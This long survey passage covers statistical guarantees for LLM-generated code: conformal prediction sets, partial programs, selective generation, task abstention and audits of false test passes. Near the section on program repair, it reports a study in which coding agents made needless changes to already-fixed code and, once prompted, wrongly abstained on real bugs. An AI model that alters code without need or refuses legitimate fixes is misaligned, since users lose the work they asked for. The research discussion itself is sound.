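The average share of nodes removed also doesn't show how often a hole replaces the whole program. An average of 82% could mean that every program loses about four fifths of its nodes, or that four fifths of the programs are removed completely and the rest lose about a tenth. A hole in place of the whole program represents the set of all programs, which other methods report as abstention, so studies of partial programs should report how often this happens.

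RisCoSet removed more nodes in total when allowed two or more holes than when allowed only one. This is surprising, because at any fixed threshold an extra hole can only reduce the number of nodes that must be removed. Xu and colleagues suggest that if a model's probabilities are unreliable, several small holes leave errors in the code between them, so calibration has to compensate with a lower threshold.

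### Skipping some of the test runs

Drawing extra programs means running many tests. RisCoSet can reduce this testing with an optional step called selective execution. It gives each program an uncertainty score, such as perplexity, which is low when the model assigns the text high probability. It accepts programs that score below a cutoff as correct and adds them to the list without running them. The others must pass the tests first.

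The user chooses the permitted label error, which is the share of all sampled programs that may enter the list untested even though they would have failed. To set the cutoff, the method tests a random sample of the programs and adds a safety margin to the observed error. For MBPP, Xu and colleagues drew 80 programs per task and tested a sample a tenth the size of the total, or about 2,000 programs. At their 99% confidence level, this gives a margin of about 3.6 percentage points.

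The table gives their results for α = 0.1:

| Permitted label error | Promised coverage | Observed coverage | Nodes removed | Test runs skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85.5% | 88.5% | 71.8% | 12.0% |
| 10% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 50.6% | 29.4% |
| 20% | 72.0% | 74.1% | 27.8% | 57.6% |
| 30% | 63.0% | 66.5% | 3.4% | 84.4% |

The guaranteed coverage is (1 − α) × (1 − label error). When α and the label error are both 10%, this is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and the observed coverage of 82.9% is just above it. But a user who chose α = 0.1 probably wanted 90% coverage.

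The holes get smaller down the table because the labels used for calibration get worse. If the list contains failing programs that resemble the model's own attempt, a partial program with a tiny hole often matches one of them, so calibration selects smaller holes. A fair comparison for the 50.6% would be the amount the full method removes at α = 0.19, which has the same promised coverage.

The 10% is also a share of all sampled programs, not just of those accepted untested. If the method skips 29.4% of the runs, up to about a third of the programs it accepts untested could fail.

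The proof behind the promised figure has two weak points. First, it treats the label error as the share of wrong programs on each task's list, but the method only limits wrongly listed programs as a share of all programs sampled across all tasks. Suppose 500 of 1,000 sampled programs pass, and the lists include those 500 plus 100 that fail. The label error is 10%, but 17% of the 600 listed programs are wrong. Second, the proof assumes that each listed program falls inside the prediction set independently and with the same probability. This is unlikely because the untested programs are the ones most predictable under the model, and the partial program comes from the model's own output.

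The results are evidence against these assumptions. Before its last step, the proof gives a miss rate of at most α^(1 − label error). When α and the label error are both 10%, this limit is 0.1^0.9, or 12.6%, so coverage should be at least 87.4%, but the observed coverage is 82.9%. With α still at 10% and a label error of 30%, coverage should be at least 80%, but it is 66.5%. The coverage figures in the table meet the guarantee only because the last step of the proof replaces this limit with a much looser one.

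Some listed programs could be faulty even if the label error were zero. Xu and colleagues define the error by comparison with the test results, so a faulty program that passes the tests counts as a correct label.

### How the list changes the coverage figure

A set that contains correct programs still counts as a miss if none of them are on the list, so the result depends on which programs the list includes. In the duplicates example, the partial program with `if x not in ??:` counts as a success if the list includes the loop version. If the benchmark's author had supplied the dictionary version instead, the same partial program would be a miss unless one of the extra samples was a loop with the same variable names.

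Xu and colleagues varied the number of extra programs from 1 to 80. Node removal fell as the number rose, but changed little beyond five. Coverage stayed above the target throughout because calibration adjusts the holes to reach the target for whatever list it has. Coverage of 90% therefore describes a different event with one extra program than with 80, so a report has to state how the experimenters built the list.

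The guarantee applies to new tasks whose lists are built in the same way as the calibration lists. If the lists for the test tasks were shorter, coverage could fall below the target even if the calibration was sound, and if they were longer, the method would look better than it is.

The extra programs also help least on hard tasks, where a study most needs them. The model may never write a passing program for such a task, which leaves only the reference in the list.

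### When almost any partial program has a correct completion

It might seem better to drop the list and ask whether any correct program fits the partial program. But this is almost always true, even with a small hole. Take the faulty attempt at the duplicates task again, and remove only the last node:

```python
def dedupe(xs):
    out = []
    for x in xs:
        if x not in xs:
            out.append(x)
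    return ??
```

Filling the hole with `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))` gives a correct program even though the loop still does nothing useful, because the last line doesn't use the loop's result. The same approach works for most functions that end with a return, provided that the code above the hole finishes without an error, does not return early and leaves the input unchanged. A method could therefore reach a correctness coverage near 100% by removing one node per function, without locating any mistakes.

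The list prevents this because neither the reference nor the dictionary version fits the partial program above. Both lack the faulty condition, so the set counts as a miss. A person or a model wrote each listed program as a solution, and such programs seldom contain a useless loop. Using the list understates correctness coverage, but it keeps the event informative about the code outside the hole.

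Even this stricter event is easier to satisfy when the holes are large. If only `def dedupe(xs):` remains, every listed program with that first line fits, and the user has learned nothing beyond the task description. Coverage of partial programs should therefore be reported with the amount of code removed, just as coverage of a list should be reported with the list's size.

### What a user can do with a hole

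If the set contains a listed correct program, the code outside the hole can stay as it is. A programmer can then concentrate on the hole, whose location is more specific help than a confidence score for the whole program. But the programmer still has to find the right filling and check the result, since the guarantee applies to the set, not to any one program in it. The program also can't be run or tested until someone fills the hole.

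Khakhar and colleagues did not test whether partial programs help people, and they note that comparing kinds of set would require user studies. The nearest evidence concerns highlighting, which marks doubtful code without removing it. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three tasks with imperfect code from Codex. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on the tokens Codex had given the lowest probability, and one with highlights on the tokens other programmers had tended to edit in the same code.

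| Highlights | Average time | Tests passed | Highlighted tokens left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 38% | – |
| Least likely tokens | 9.6 minutes | 30% | 74% |
| Tokens that others edited | 8.6 minutes | 50% | 35% |

Highlighting unlikely tokens gave no benefit. Highlighting the tokens that others had edited made people faster than highlighting unlikely ones, although the differences in tests passed were not statistically significant. Such edit records don't exist for a new task, so this condition only shows what good highlights could achieve.

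In the last column, which matters most for holes, programmers kept 74% of the tokens to which the model gave a low probability. Many of these tokens were in places with several good options, such as the name of a new variable, and were not mistakes. Both hole-based methods rely on the same kind of probability, and they delete the code instead of marking it.

*R-U-SURE?* (Johnson, Tarlow and Walder, 2023) samples several programs, treats each as one the user might want, and marks tokens as unsure in the way that would be most useful to the user on average. In one illustration, a correct token earns 1 point if unmarked and 0.7 if marked, because the user has to check it. A wrong token loses 1 point if unmarked and 0.3 if marked.

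If a token is right with probability p, leaving it unmarked is worth 2p − 1 on average, marking it is worth p − 0.3, and omitting it is worth 0. Marking is best when p is between 0.3 and 0.7, and omission is best only below 0.3. With these weights, a group of tokens that programmers keep 74% of the time should stay in the program unmarked. The method has no coverage guarantee, but it accounts for the loss from removing good code, which a coverage target does not.

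A study of partial programs could also directly measure how often filling the holes produces working code. It could have the model fill the holes ten times for each test task, run the tests on the completed programs, and calculate the share of tasks on which at least one program passes. This is the test-pass coverage of a finite set, so it can be compared with the coverage from drawing ten whole programs from the same model. If the ten completed programs do no better than the ten whole programs, the partial program has not made working code easier to find.

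## Returning one program or abstaining

A user who cannot test or compare several programs may prefer to get only one, or none when the system is unsure. The main measure is then the *error among answers*, the share of returned programs that are wrong. Statisticians call this approach selective prediction, and they call the error among answers the selective risk or the false discovery rate. Their papers often use "coverage" for the share of tasks that the system answers, but *share answered* is a clearer name because conformal coverage describes sets.

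Neither figure means much alone, because a system can reach a low error by answering only a few easy tasks. The allowed error also limits how many tasks a system can answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* that if a model is right on a share π of tasks, and at most a share r of the answers may be wrong, no rule can answer more than π/(1 − r) of the tasks. At least 1 − r of the answers must be right, and the model has right answers for only π of the tasks. For example, a model that is right on 57% of tasks can answer at most 81% of them if up to 30% of its answers may be wrong.

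### Selective code generation

*Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (Jeong, Kim and Park, 2026) applies this approach to code. The model writes one program per task, and the method returns it only if its confidence score reaches a threshold. By default, the score is the average log-probability the model assigned to the program's tokens. Calibrating the threshold requires labeling each calibration program right or wrong.

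The labels use α-code entailment. A program meets this standard if it gives the correct output with probability at least 1 − α on an input from a test generator. α is the largest share of inputs on which a single program may fail, not a miss rate over tasks. The generator is a fuzzer, and the reference solution provides the correct output for each input.

The default α is 0.35, so code expected to fail on up to 35% of the generated inputs still counts as correct. This is very lenient. A leap-year function that always returns "no" is wrong for 97 years in every 400, or about 24%, so it would count as correct if the fuzzer chose years uniformly.

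The method labels a program correct if a binomial lower bound on its pass rate is at least 1 − α. The bound follows the same reasoning as the earlier limit for n passed tests and has confidence 1 − ε_E, where ε_E is 0.05 by default. Seven passes in seven tests are enough, because 0.65⁷ is just under 0.05. Programs that fail some tests can also qualify, for instance with 18 passes in 21 tests or 108 in 150.

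The method draws tests one at a time and stops when the bound is high enough or it has run 150 tests. This weakens the proof, which assumes the number of tests is fixed in advance. A program with a true pass rate just under 65% gets many chances to qualify, and has about a 10% chance of doing so within the first 20 tests, twice the nominal 5%. The practical effect is probably small, since it mostly concerns programs with pass rates close to 65%.

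The next step is to account for wrong labels. Let R be the true error among answers, by the standard of α-code entailment, and let R̂ be the error according to the labels. A wrong answer either has the label "wrong", in which case R̂ includes it, or has the label "correct" by mistake, which should happen with probability at most ε_E. Therefore

R ≤ ε_E + R̂.

R̂ also has to be estimated from a finite calibration set, so the method replaces it with a binomial upper bound. It then looks for the lowest threshold that keeps the total within the target. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration tasks and the target is 30%. The method sorts the tasks by score and starts with the 500 highest. If 100 of those programs are labeled wrong, the upper bound is about 24.5%, and adding 5% gives 29.5%. This is within the target, so the method tries the 750 highest. If 200 of those are labeled wrong, the observed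 error is 26.7%, and adding 5% exceeds the target even without the upper bound. The method then tries the 625 highest, halfway between 500 and 750.

With 1,000 tasks, the search takes ten steps, so each bound uses a tenth of the permitted failure probability, δ. The default δ is 0.1, which gives a PAC guarantee with 90% confidence. If no threshold meets the target, the method still returns a threshold, along with the higher bound it does satisfy. This happened with CodeLlama 13B, which solved only about 5% of the problems in one test. A user therefore needs to check the returned bound against the target.

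### What the method achieved with GPT-4o

Jeong and colleagues prepared about 8,400 problems from APPS, each with at least 600 fuzzed tests. The table gives averages over 50 random splits into calibration and test tasks, with a target of 30%.

| How the method sets the threshold | Error among answers | Share answered |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold, every task answered | 43.1% | 100% |
| Labels from exact match with the reference | 2.0% | 0.0% |
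| Labels from 21 tests | 22.6% | 33.9% |
| Labels from up to 150 tests | 22.4% | 33.7% |
| Up to 150 tests, but without adding ε_E | 28.0% | 46.3% |

Selection roughly halved the error, but GPT-4o then answered only a third of the tasks. Labeling programs by exact match with the reference left almost no tasks answered, because it marks nearly every program wrong and so no threshold looks safe. Without the allowance for wrong labels (last row), the method answers 46% of tasks, but with one of the models tested the error exceeded the target more often than the guarantee allows.

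A perfect selector with the same 22.4% error could have answered 73% of the tasks, so the confidence score is a weak guide to which programs are right. Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in mathematics. Average log-probability ranked answers better than chance but met none of their error targets, which ranged from 0.5% to 2%. Having a model solve each problem again and comparing the results worked much better, returning 76% of answers with an error below 1.5%. Their task was easier, though, since only 4.3% of the original answers were wrong.

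Jeong and colleagues say that the 21-test version answers fewer tasks because it has too few tests to judge the programs, but in their own table it answered slightly more with GPT-4o on APPS. With GPT-4.1 on four other programming languages, the full version's largest advantage was 1.5 percentage points, in C++. The lenient α probably explains these small differences. When seven passes are enough to label a program correct, having 150 tests instead of 21 changes few labels. At α = 0.1, a program would need 29 passes in a row, so the 21-test version could not label any program correct. Both versions used fuzzed tests, so the comparison shows the effect of the number of tests, not their source.

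The paper also proposes FuzzEval, the use of fuzzed tests to evaluate models as well as to calibrate them. GPT-4o passed the original APPS tests on 51.5% of problems. With the fuzzed tests added, it passed every test on 48.3%. Allowing failures on 30% of inputs raised this to 57.7%, so about one in six of the programs counted as correct under that tolerance fail at least one test. The 22.4% in the table therefore understates the share of returned programs that fail at least one test, but the paper does not report that share.

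With DeepSeek-R1, whose error without selection was 23.4%, the choice of target made a large difference:

| Target | Error among answers | Share answered |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.3% | 7.6% |
| 20% | 13.2% | 51.5% |
| 25% | 18.3% | 77.8% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 99.5% |

Near the bottom of this range, a small change in the target determines whether the system is useful. This is partly because a fixed 5% is set aside for wrong labels, which is a third of a 15% target. The safety margin needed for a PAC guarantee also contributes. *LEC* (2025) needs a smaller margin because it limits the error among answers with a marginal guarantee instead.

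### One system, several success rates

A report can present the GPT-4o result in very different ways. Out of 1,000 tasks, the system answers 337 and abstains on 663. About 75 of the answers are wrong and 262 are right.

| What the figure measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right programs among the answers | 262 / 337 | 77.6% |
| Tasks that end with a right program | 262 / 1,000 | 26% |
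| Tasks without a wrong answer | (262 + 663) / 1,000 | 92.5% |

The last figure is the system's "coverage" if abstentions count as successes, as they do in some methods that return sampled sets. All three figures are accurate, and readers can calculate the rest from the error rate among answers and the share of tasks answered. Multiplying these two gives the error over all tasks, which is 0.337 × 0.224, or about 7.5%.

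Without selection, GPT-4o would have returned 569 right programs and 431 wrong ones. The threshold therefore removed about 356 wrong programs and 307 right ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does compared with no program.

Some studies report the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong programs that the system accepts. Here it is 75 out of 431, or 17%. He and colleagues set their abstention threshold by limiting this rate. A low false-positive rate does not ensure a low error rate among the system's answers. For example, if 90% of a model's programs are wrong, and the system accepts 5% of the wrong ones and half of the right ones, then 47% of its answers are wrong.

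*Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai et al., 2025) reports both the abstention rate and "reliable accuracy", the share of returned programs that are correct. These two numbers are enough to fill in the table above.

### Refusing tasks the model is likely to fail

*Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, May 2026) presents CodeRefuser, which decides whether the model should attempt a task. CodeRefuser uses H@k, the probability that k sampled programs are all wrong, which equals 1 − pass@k.

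By default, the model should refuse a task if H@3 is above 20%. If samples are independent, this means refusing any task on which a single program passes less than about 42% of the time. A new task has no tests, however, so CodeRefuser has to rely on agreement among samples:

1. The model writes 64 programs and 64 test cases.
2. CodeRefuser runs the programs and discards tests that look invalid.
3. It groups programs that give identical outputs on the remaining tests into execution clusters.
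4. It refuses the task if no cluster holds a large enough share of the programs. Another version refuses if the programs are spread too widely over the clusters.

The second step matters because correct programs may disagree on inputs that the task does not allow. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model's tests for a Fibonacci function may include a negative position. One correct program raises an error, another returns 0, and a third recurses forever. To avoid treating such programs as different, CodeRefuser removes tests on which too many programs fail to run, and then tests with the most varied outputs. But varied outputs can also mean that the task is hard and the model is guessing. Removing too many of these tests would make the programs seem to agree, so the method limits how many it removes.

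Calibration tasks have trusted tests, which Learn Then Test uses to choose the thresholds. But the risk it controls is H@k for an attempted task and zero for a refused one. If the rule attempts 40% of tasks, and H@3 averages 50% on them, the risk is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, which meets the target. The guarantee limits only this average over all tasks, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as if it held for every attempted task. The guarantee corresponds to the 92.5% in the earlier table, not the 77.6%.

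They measured the rule's precision, which is the share of refused tasks that the model was right to refuse. They judged this from 256 samples per task and the benchmark's own tests. On HumanEval with DeepSeek-Coder 33B, the rule's precision was 72%. Estimating H@3 directly from the model's unfiltered tests gave 39%, hardly better than the 36% from refusing every task. On MBPP with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, CodeRefuser refused about 30% of the tasks, whereas a rule based on perplexity had to refuse more than 80% to keep the risk within the target.

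Zhou and colleagues leave out recall, the share of tasks deserving refusal that the rule refuses, because a rule can reach 100% by refusing everything. But a rule can also achieve high precision by refusing only the most obvious cases. Recall can be calculated from precision and the F1-score, which combines the two. For Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval, recall was only a little over 40%, despite a precision of 73%.

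The system also fails to abstain on a task if the model keeps making the same mistake. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) sampled six programs for each easy problem in LiveCodeBench. Of the problems with at least three wrong programs, 31% for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B had five or six programs with the same wrong behaviour. The share fell to 6% when three programs came from each model. Clusters that mix two models are therefore better evidence of correctness than clusters from one.

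### Do the thresholds carry over to another benchmark?

The guarantee assumes that calibration tasks and new tasks come from the same source. Zhou and colleagues argue that their rules also transfer to other datasets, "with no significant decline in performance". Their evidence is a single experiment that calibrated on MBPP and tested on HumanEval. The table gives the precision of the version that uses cluster size. The middle column is an estimate from baselines that refused every task.

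| Model | Calibrated on HumanEval | Refusing every task | Calibrated on MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 72.0% | 36% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 73.3% | 18% | 40.6% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 91.7% | 72% | 91.5% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 61.4% | 32% | 72.1% |

Three of the four models support the claim, but for Qwen2.5-Coder most of the refusals became mistaken. Chance may explain part of this drop in precision, because the ordinary HumanEval test split has only about 66 tasks, and the model should have refused around a dozen of them. CodeLlama's high precision is less impressive because it fails on most tasks anyway.

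The two benchmarks are also similar, since both require short Python functions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about transfer from such exercises to changes in a large codebase, and Zhou and colleagues did not test transfer in the other direction.

### Abstention in program repair

Google tested abstention on a system that repairs bugs in the company's code, to spare developers from reviewing patches that were unlikely to work (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025, *Abstain and Validate*). The researchers collected 174 bugs reported by people and had the system try to repair each one 20 times. A patch succeeded if it passed a hidden test that had failed before the developers' own fix.

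Their first filter runs before any repair is attempted. A model reads the bug report, along with guidelines on what makes a bug easy to fix, and predicts the probability that a repair will succeed. The system abstains if that probability is below 50%. The second filter is applied to finished patches. After the usual build and regression tests, a model writes a description of what a good fix should do and scores the patch against that description.

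The last column below is the number of bugs multiplied by the success rate, which is how many good patches developers could expect if they saw one patch per bug.

| Filter | Bugs with a patch to show | Success rate | Good patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | 20 |
| Abstention only | 39 | 21% | 8 |
| Abstention, and patches judged correct | 33 | 29% | 10 |
| Abstention, and top quarter of scores | 25 | 35% | 9 |
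| Abstention, and top tenth of scores | 12 | 53% | 6 |

With the strictest filter, developers would see about 6 bad patches instead of 154, but they would also lose about two thirds of the good ones, and more than 90% of bugs would get no patch.

These thresholds have no statistical guarantee. Cambronero and colleagues chose the 50% limit on separate bugs, but set the score cutoffs by ranking the patches under evaluation. The 53% also comes from only 12 bugs, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 25% and 80%.

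The second filter can repeat the repair system's mistakes. In one report, a number was supposed to lose its decimal places only in a particular situation, but the patch removed them everywhere. The model's description of a good fix also omitted this condition, so the filter approved the patch.

On 198 crashes caused by missing values (null pointer exceptions), the strictest patch filter raised the share of acceptable patches from 38% to 62%. Filtering helped less on 50 memory errors and similar faults, which came with tests that reproduced the bug. Half of the patches that passed those tests were acceptable, and the best filter raised this to 65%. When developers were shown four unfiltered patches that passed the test, at least one was acceptable 74% of the time. Showing four patches therefore worked better than showing one filtered patch, provided that developers were willing to read all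 four.

All the human-reported bugs in the study required code changes. In practice, some reports describe bugs that someone has already fixed, and the right response is to do nothing. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave coding agents 200 such tasks, and the agents made needless changes in 35% to 65% of them. Telling the agent to reproduce the bug first, and to leave the code alone if the bug was gone, raised GPT-5.4 mini's rate of correct abstention from 60.5% to 88.5%. But on 150 bugs with a faulty earlier fix, the same instruction raised its rate of wrong abstention from 77% to 94%. The instruction made the agent more likely to abstain in general, but no better at recognising when it should.

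## Correcting test-pass coverage for errors in the check

Test-pass coverage can misjudge a prediction set in two ways. If the set contains a passing program but no correct one, it counts as a success when it should be a miss. If the set contains a correct program but no passing one, it counts as a miss when it should be a success. On all other sets the tests and the truth agree. Therefore

correctness coverage = test-pass coverage − P(a passing program but no correct one) + P(a correct program but no passing one).

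Jeong and colleagues start from the same identity for single programs. Their allowance for wrong labels comes from dropping the term for false rejections, which only helps. The same step works for sets. If γ is the share of sets with a passing program but no correct one, then

correctness coverage ≥ test-pass coverage − γ.

A method that guarantees test-pass coverage of 1 − α therefore guarantees correctness coverage of at least 1 − α − γ. With a 90% test-pass target and γ = 8%, correctness coverage is at least 82%.

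γ is a property of whole sets. A set with three false passes and one correct program adds nothing to it. The false-pass rates that audits of single programs have measured are therefore no substitute for γ.

The conformal guarantee for passing the tests holds no matter how poor the tests are. The ranking argument requires only exchangeable scores, and running the same kind of tests on every task preserves exchangeability. If a check accepted every program, for example, calibration would choose one draw per task, and coverage measured by that check would be 100% whether or not any of the programs were correct.

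### False passes make the sets too small

Suppose each program a model writes is correct with probability 0.2, a false pass with probability 0.1, and otherwise fails the tests. A program passes with probability 0.3, so seven draws are enough for a 90% target:

- test-pass coverage = 1 − 0.7⁷ = 91.8%
- correctness coverage = 1 − 0.8⁷ = 79.0%

In about 13% of the sets, every passing program is wrong. Reaching 90% correctness coverage takes 11 draws. A method such as GPS stops at seven draws because it records the first passing program for each calibration task, and that program sometimes comes before the first correct one.

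Returning only the first program that passes is worse, because that program is correct with probability 0.2/0.3, or two thirds, however many programs are drawn. With at most seven draws, the user gets a correct program on 61% of tasks. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes the general point that drawing more programs until one passes cannot lower the probability that a passing program is wrong.

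Real tasks differ in difficulty, which widens the gap. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with a 0.6 chance that a draw is correct, and half are hard, with a 0.02 chance. On either kind, a draw has a 0.05 chance of being a false pass. Of the programs that pass on the first draw, 86% are correct. But a search that reaches the tenth draw is almost certainly on a hard task, and if the first pass comes on that draw, the program is correct only 29% of the time.

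These late passes matter most in calibration, because the hardest tasks determine the threshold. In this example, test-pass coverage is 90.6% after 23 draws, but correctness coverage is only 68.6%. Reaching 90% correctness coverage would take 80 draws.

Stroebl and colleagues observed this pattern on HumanEval. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model, used the original tests as the check, and ran the larger EvalPlus test suite on the programs that passed. Tasks that needed more attempts were more prone to false passes. When they penalized returning a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. Passing programs from weaker models were also wrong more often, so a comparison based on test-pass coverage favors the weaker model. Much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

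### Larger sets and shared mistakes

A larger set has more chances to contain a false pass. If each wrong program passes with probability 0.05, independently of the others, the chance that a set of wrong programs includes at least one false pass is:

| Wrong programs in the set | Chance of a false pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 25 | 72% |
| 100 | 99% |

Suppose a model writes no correct program within 25 draws on 15% of tasks, and the sets for all other tasks contain a correct program that passes. In 72% of those failures, an incorrect program would pass the tests, so the set would count as covered. Test-pass coverage would be 95.8% and correctness coverage 85%, so the error floor would appear to be 4.2% instead of 15%.

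Shared mistakes change this calculation. If all 25 wrong programs for a task behave identically, they pass or fail together, and the chance of a false pass stays at 5%. In an intermediate case, the tests could pass half of the wrong programs on a tenth of the tasks and none on the rest. The average false-pass rate is still 5%, but at least one of the 25 wrong programs passes on about 10% of tasks.

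When a set contains several passing programs, shared mistakes make it less likely that at least one is correct. Suppose a set has four passing programs, each wrong with probability one third. If the mistakes are independent, all four are wrong only 1.2% of the time. If the programs are always wrong together, this rises to 33%, the same as for a single program.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) shows how strong the sharing can be. Coding agents wrote programs in three languages from one specification for a missile-launch decision. The researchers kept the 48 programs that passed 200 random tests and ran them on a million more inputs. The average program failed on 387 of these. A program with that failure rate passes 200 random tests about 93% of the time.

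Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. A majority vote among three programs failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with fewer than one if failures were independent. Using different models and languages did not prevent joint failures. Ron and colleagues traced many of them to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous.

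### What the theory of noisy labels covers

Statisticians have studied conformal prediction with wrong calibration labels, mostly for classifiers, and much of their work is reassuring. In *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*, Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024) calibrated an image classifier on one person's labels and measured coverage of the majority vote of about 50 people. That person disagreed with the majority on about 5% of images. Coverage was about 93%, above the intended 90%.

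It rose because a wrong label usually names a class that the classifier considers unlikely. Such a label gets a high score, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets. The general condition in their first theorem is that, for every t,

P(noisy score ≤ t) ≤ P(true score ≤ t).

When noisy scores tend to be higher than true ones in this sense, coverage of the true labels is at least 1 − α.

False passes have the opposite effect. A method for code records either the lowest score among a task's accepted programs or the number of draws up to the first accepted program, and an extra accepted program can lower that number but never raise it. If the check makes false passes but no false rejections, the recorded score is therefore at or below the true score on every task, and the theorem does not apply. It applies when the check makes only false rejections, which agrees with the earlier result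 for expanded admission.

Noise can also reduce coverage in ordinary classification. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, an earlier version of the same work, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) relabelled examples of the rarest class as the most common one, and coverage fell. They also prove that any real noise lowers coverage for at least one score function.

Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, give a formula that covers both directions. Let F(t) be the probability that the true score is at most t, and F̃(t) the same for the noisy score. If t̂ is the calibrated threshold, coverage is at least

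1 − α + E[F(t̂) − F̃(t̂)].

They prove this for each class and extend it to overall coverage. In the example with seven draws, the score is the number of draws, so F(7) = 79.0% and F̃(7) = 91.8%. The difference, about −13 percentage points, is the net effect of the two error terms in the identity.

Sesia and colleagues use the formula to adjust the threshold, but their method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label. For code, this would unrealistically require every wrong program to have the same chance of passing, whatever the task or fault. A leap-year function that always returns "no" soon fails when given random tests, while one that checks only for divisibility by 4 often passes 150 of them. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) makes the same assumption and leaves input-dependent noise to future work.

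A cruder remedy is to calibrate at a stricter level when the noise has a known maximum size. Einbinder and colleagues add this correction to α in both versions, but it should be subtracted, because adding it would make the sets smaller. They also warn that the size of the noise is hard to estimate without clean labels. For code, people can get some clean labels by checking a sample of the sets more closely.

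### An audit of 250 sets

Suppose a study returns prediction sets for 250 randomly chosen test tasks, never abstains, and finds a passing program in 230 of them. Its test-pass coverage is 92%. An audit could proceed as follows:

1. Write down how to interpret unclear task descriptions before looking at any programs.
2. Divide the sets into those with a passing program and those without, and draw a random sample from each group.
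3. Check the programs in each sampled set with stronger tests, careful reading or, where possible, a proof. Start with the programs that passed.
4. Stop when a program turns out to be correct. Record that a set has no correct program only after checking all of them, including those that failed the tests.
5. Weight each group's result by the group's share of all sets.

The auditors check 60 of the 230 apparent successes and all 20 misses:

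| Result of the tests | Sets | Audited | Correct program found | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program passes | 230 | 60 | 54 | 207 |
| No program passes | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 250 | 80 | 56 | 209 |

Six of the 60 apparent successes have no correct program, and two of the misses have one. The estimated correctness coverage is

0.92 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.10 = 83.6%.

The unweighted share would be only 70% (56 out of 80), because the auditors examined every miss but only about a quarter of the successes.

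Like any estimate from a sample, the 83.6% needs a confidence bound. Let p be the test-pass coverage, a the share of apparent successes with a correct program, and b the share of misses with one. If n is the number of sets, and the auditors check m₁ successes and m₀ misses, the squared standard error is approximately

p²a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − p)²b(1 − b)/m₀ + (a − b)²p(1 − p)/n.

The three terms are 0.00127, 0.00003 and 0.00019, which give a standard error of 3.9 percentage points. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives a lower bound of about 77% with 95% confidence.

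This bound relies on a normal approximation, which is rough with only six errors. A safer bound ignores the correct programs among the misses and multiplies two exact binomial limits, each with 97.5% confidence. The limits are 87.9% for the share of sets with a passing program and 79.5% for the share of those sets with a correct one. Their product, about 70%, holds with at least 95% confidence.

Most of the uncertainty comes from auditing only 60 of the apparent successes. If the auditors checked all 230 and found the same error rate, the approximate bound would rise to about 80%. The misses matter much less here, because the estimate would be only 90.8% even if all 20 contained a correct program.

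### Reusing error rates from an earlier audit

Another common correction starts from the check's error rates. Let q₁ be the share of sets with a correct program that also have a passing one, and q₀ the share of sets without a correct program that have no passing one. The Rogan–Gladen estimate, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to models that judge answers, is

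(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

From the last column of the audit table, q₁ is 207/209, or 99.0%, and q₀ is 18/41, or 43.9%. With these rates, the formula gives the same 83.6%. Without weighting, the 80 audited sets would give q₁ = 54/56 and q₀ = 18/24, and the formula would give 93.8%. That is higher than the test-pass coverage, even though the auditors found false passes to be the larger problem.

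This formula is attractive because a study could take q₀ and q₁ from an earlier audit. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing them requires the check to make errors at the same rates on the new model's output, and that the estimate becomes unstable when q₀ + q₁ − 1 is small. Here that number is only 0.43, and raising q₀ from 44% to 60% would change the estimate from 83.6% to 88.1%.

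For prediction sets, the rates also depend on set size. In the earlier example with independent false passes, q₀ is 95% for sets of one program and 28% for sets of 25. An audit of small sets therefore cannot correct the results for large ones.

### Recalibrating on audited labels

An audit of the test tasks corrects the reported figure but does not improve the sets. To make the sets large enough, auditors have to check the calibration tasks too. For a method that counts draws, they read each task's passing programs in order until they find a correct one, then record its position. They can skip the programs that failed the tests, since missing a correct program only makes the sets larger. If two thirds of passing programs are correct, they read about 1.5 programs per task on average, as long as each task has enough passing programs.

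Checking every calibration task may still be too expensive. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) combines cheap labels with expert ones and limits the share of wrong labels in the final dataset. The method was tested on text, images and protein structures, but it could also work for code. The cheap label would be the position of the first passing program, and the expert label the position of the first correct one. The method also needs an uncertainty score for each task, such as how much the passing programs disagree on new inputs.

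Suppose there are 1,000 calibration tasks and at most 5% of the labels may be wrong:

1. Experts label 200 tasks drawn at random, with replacement.
2. For each possible uncertainty cutoff, count the draws that fall at or below the cutoff and have a wrong cheap label.
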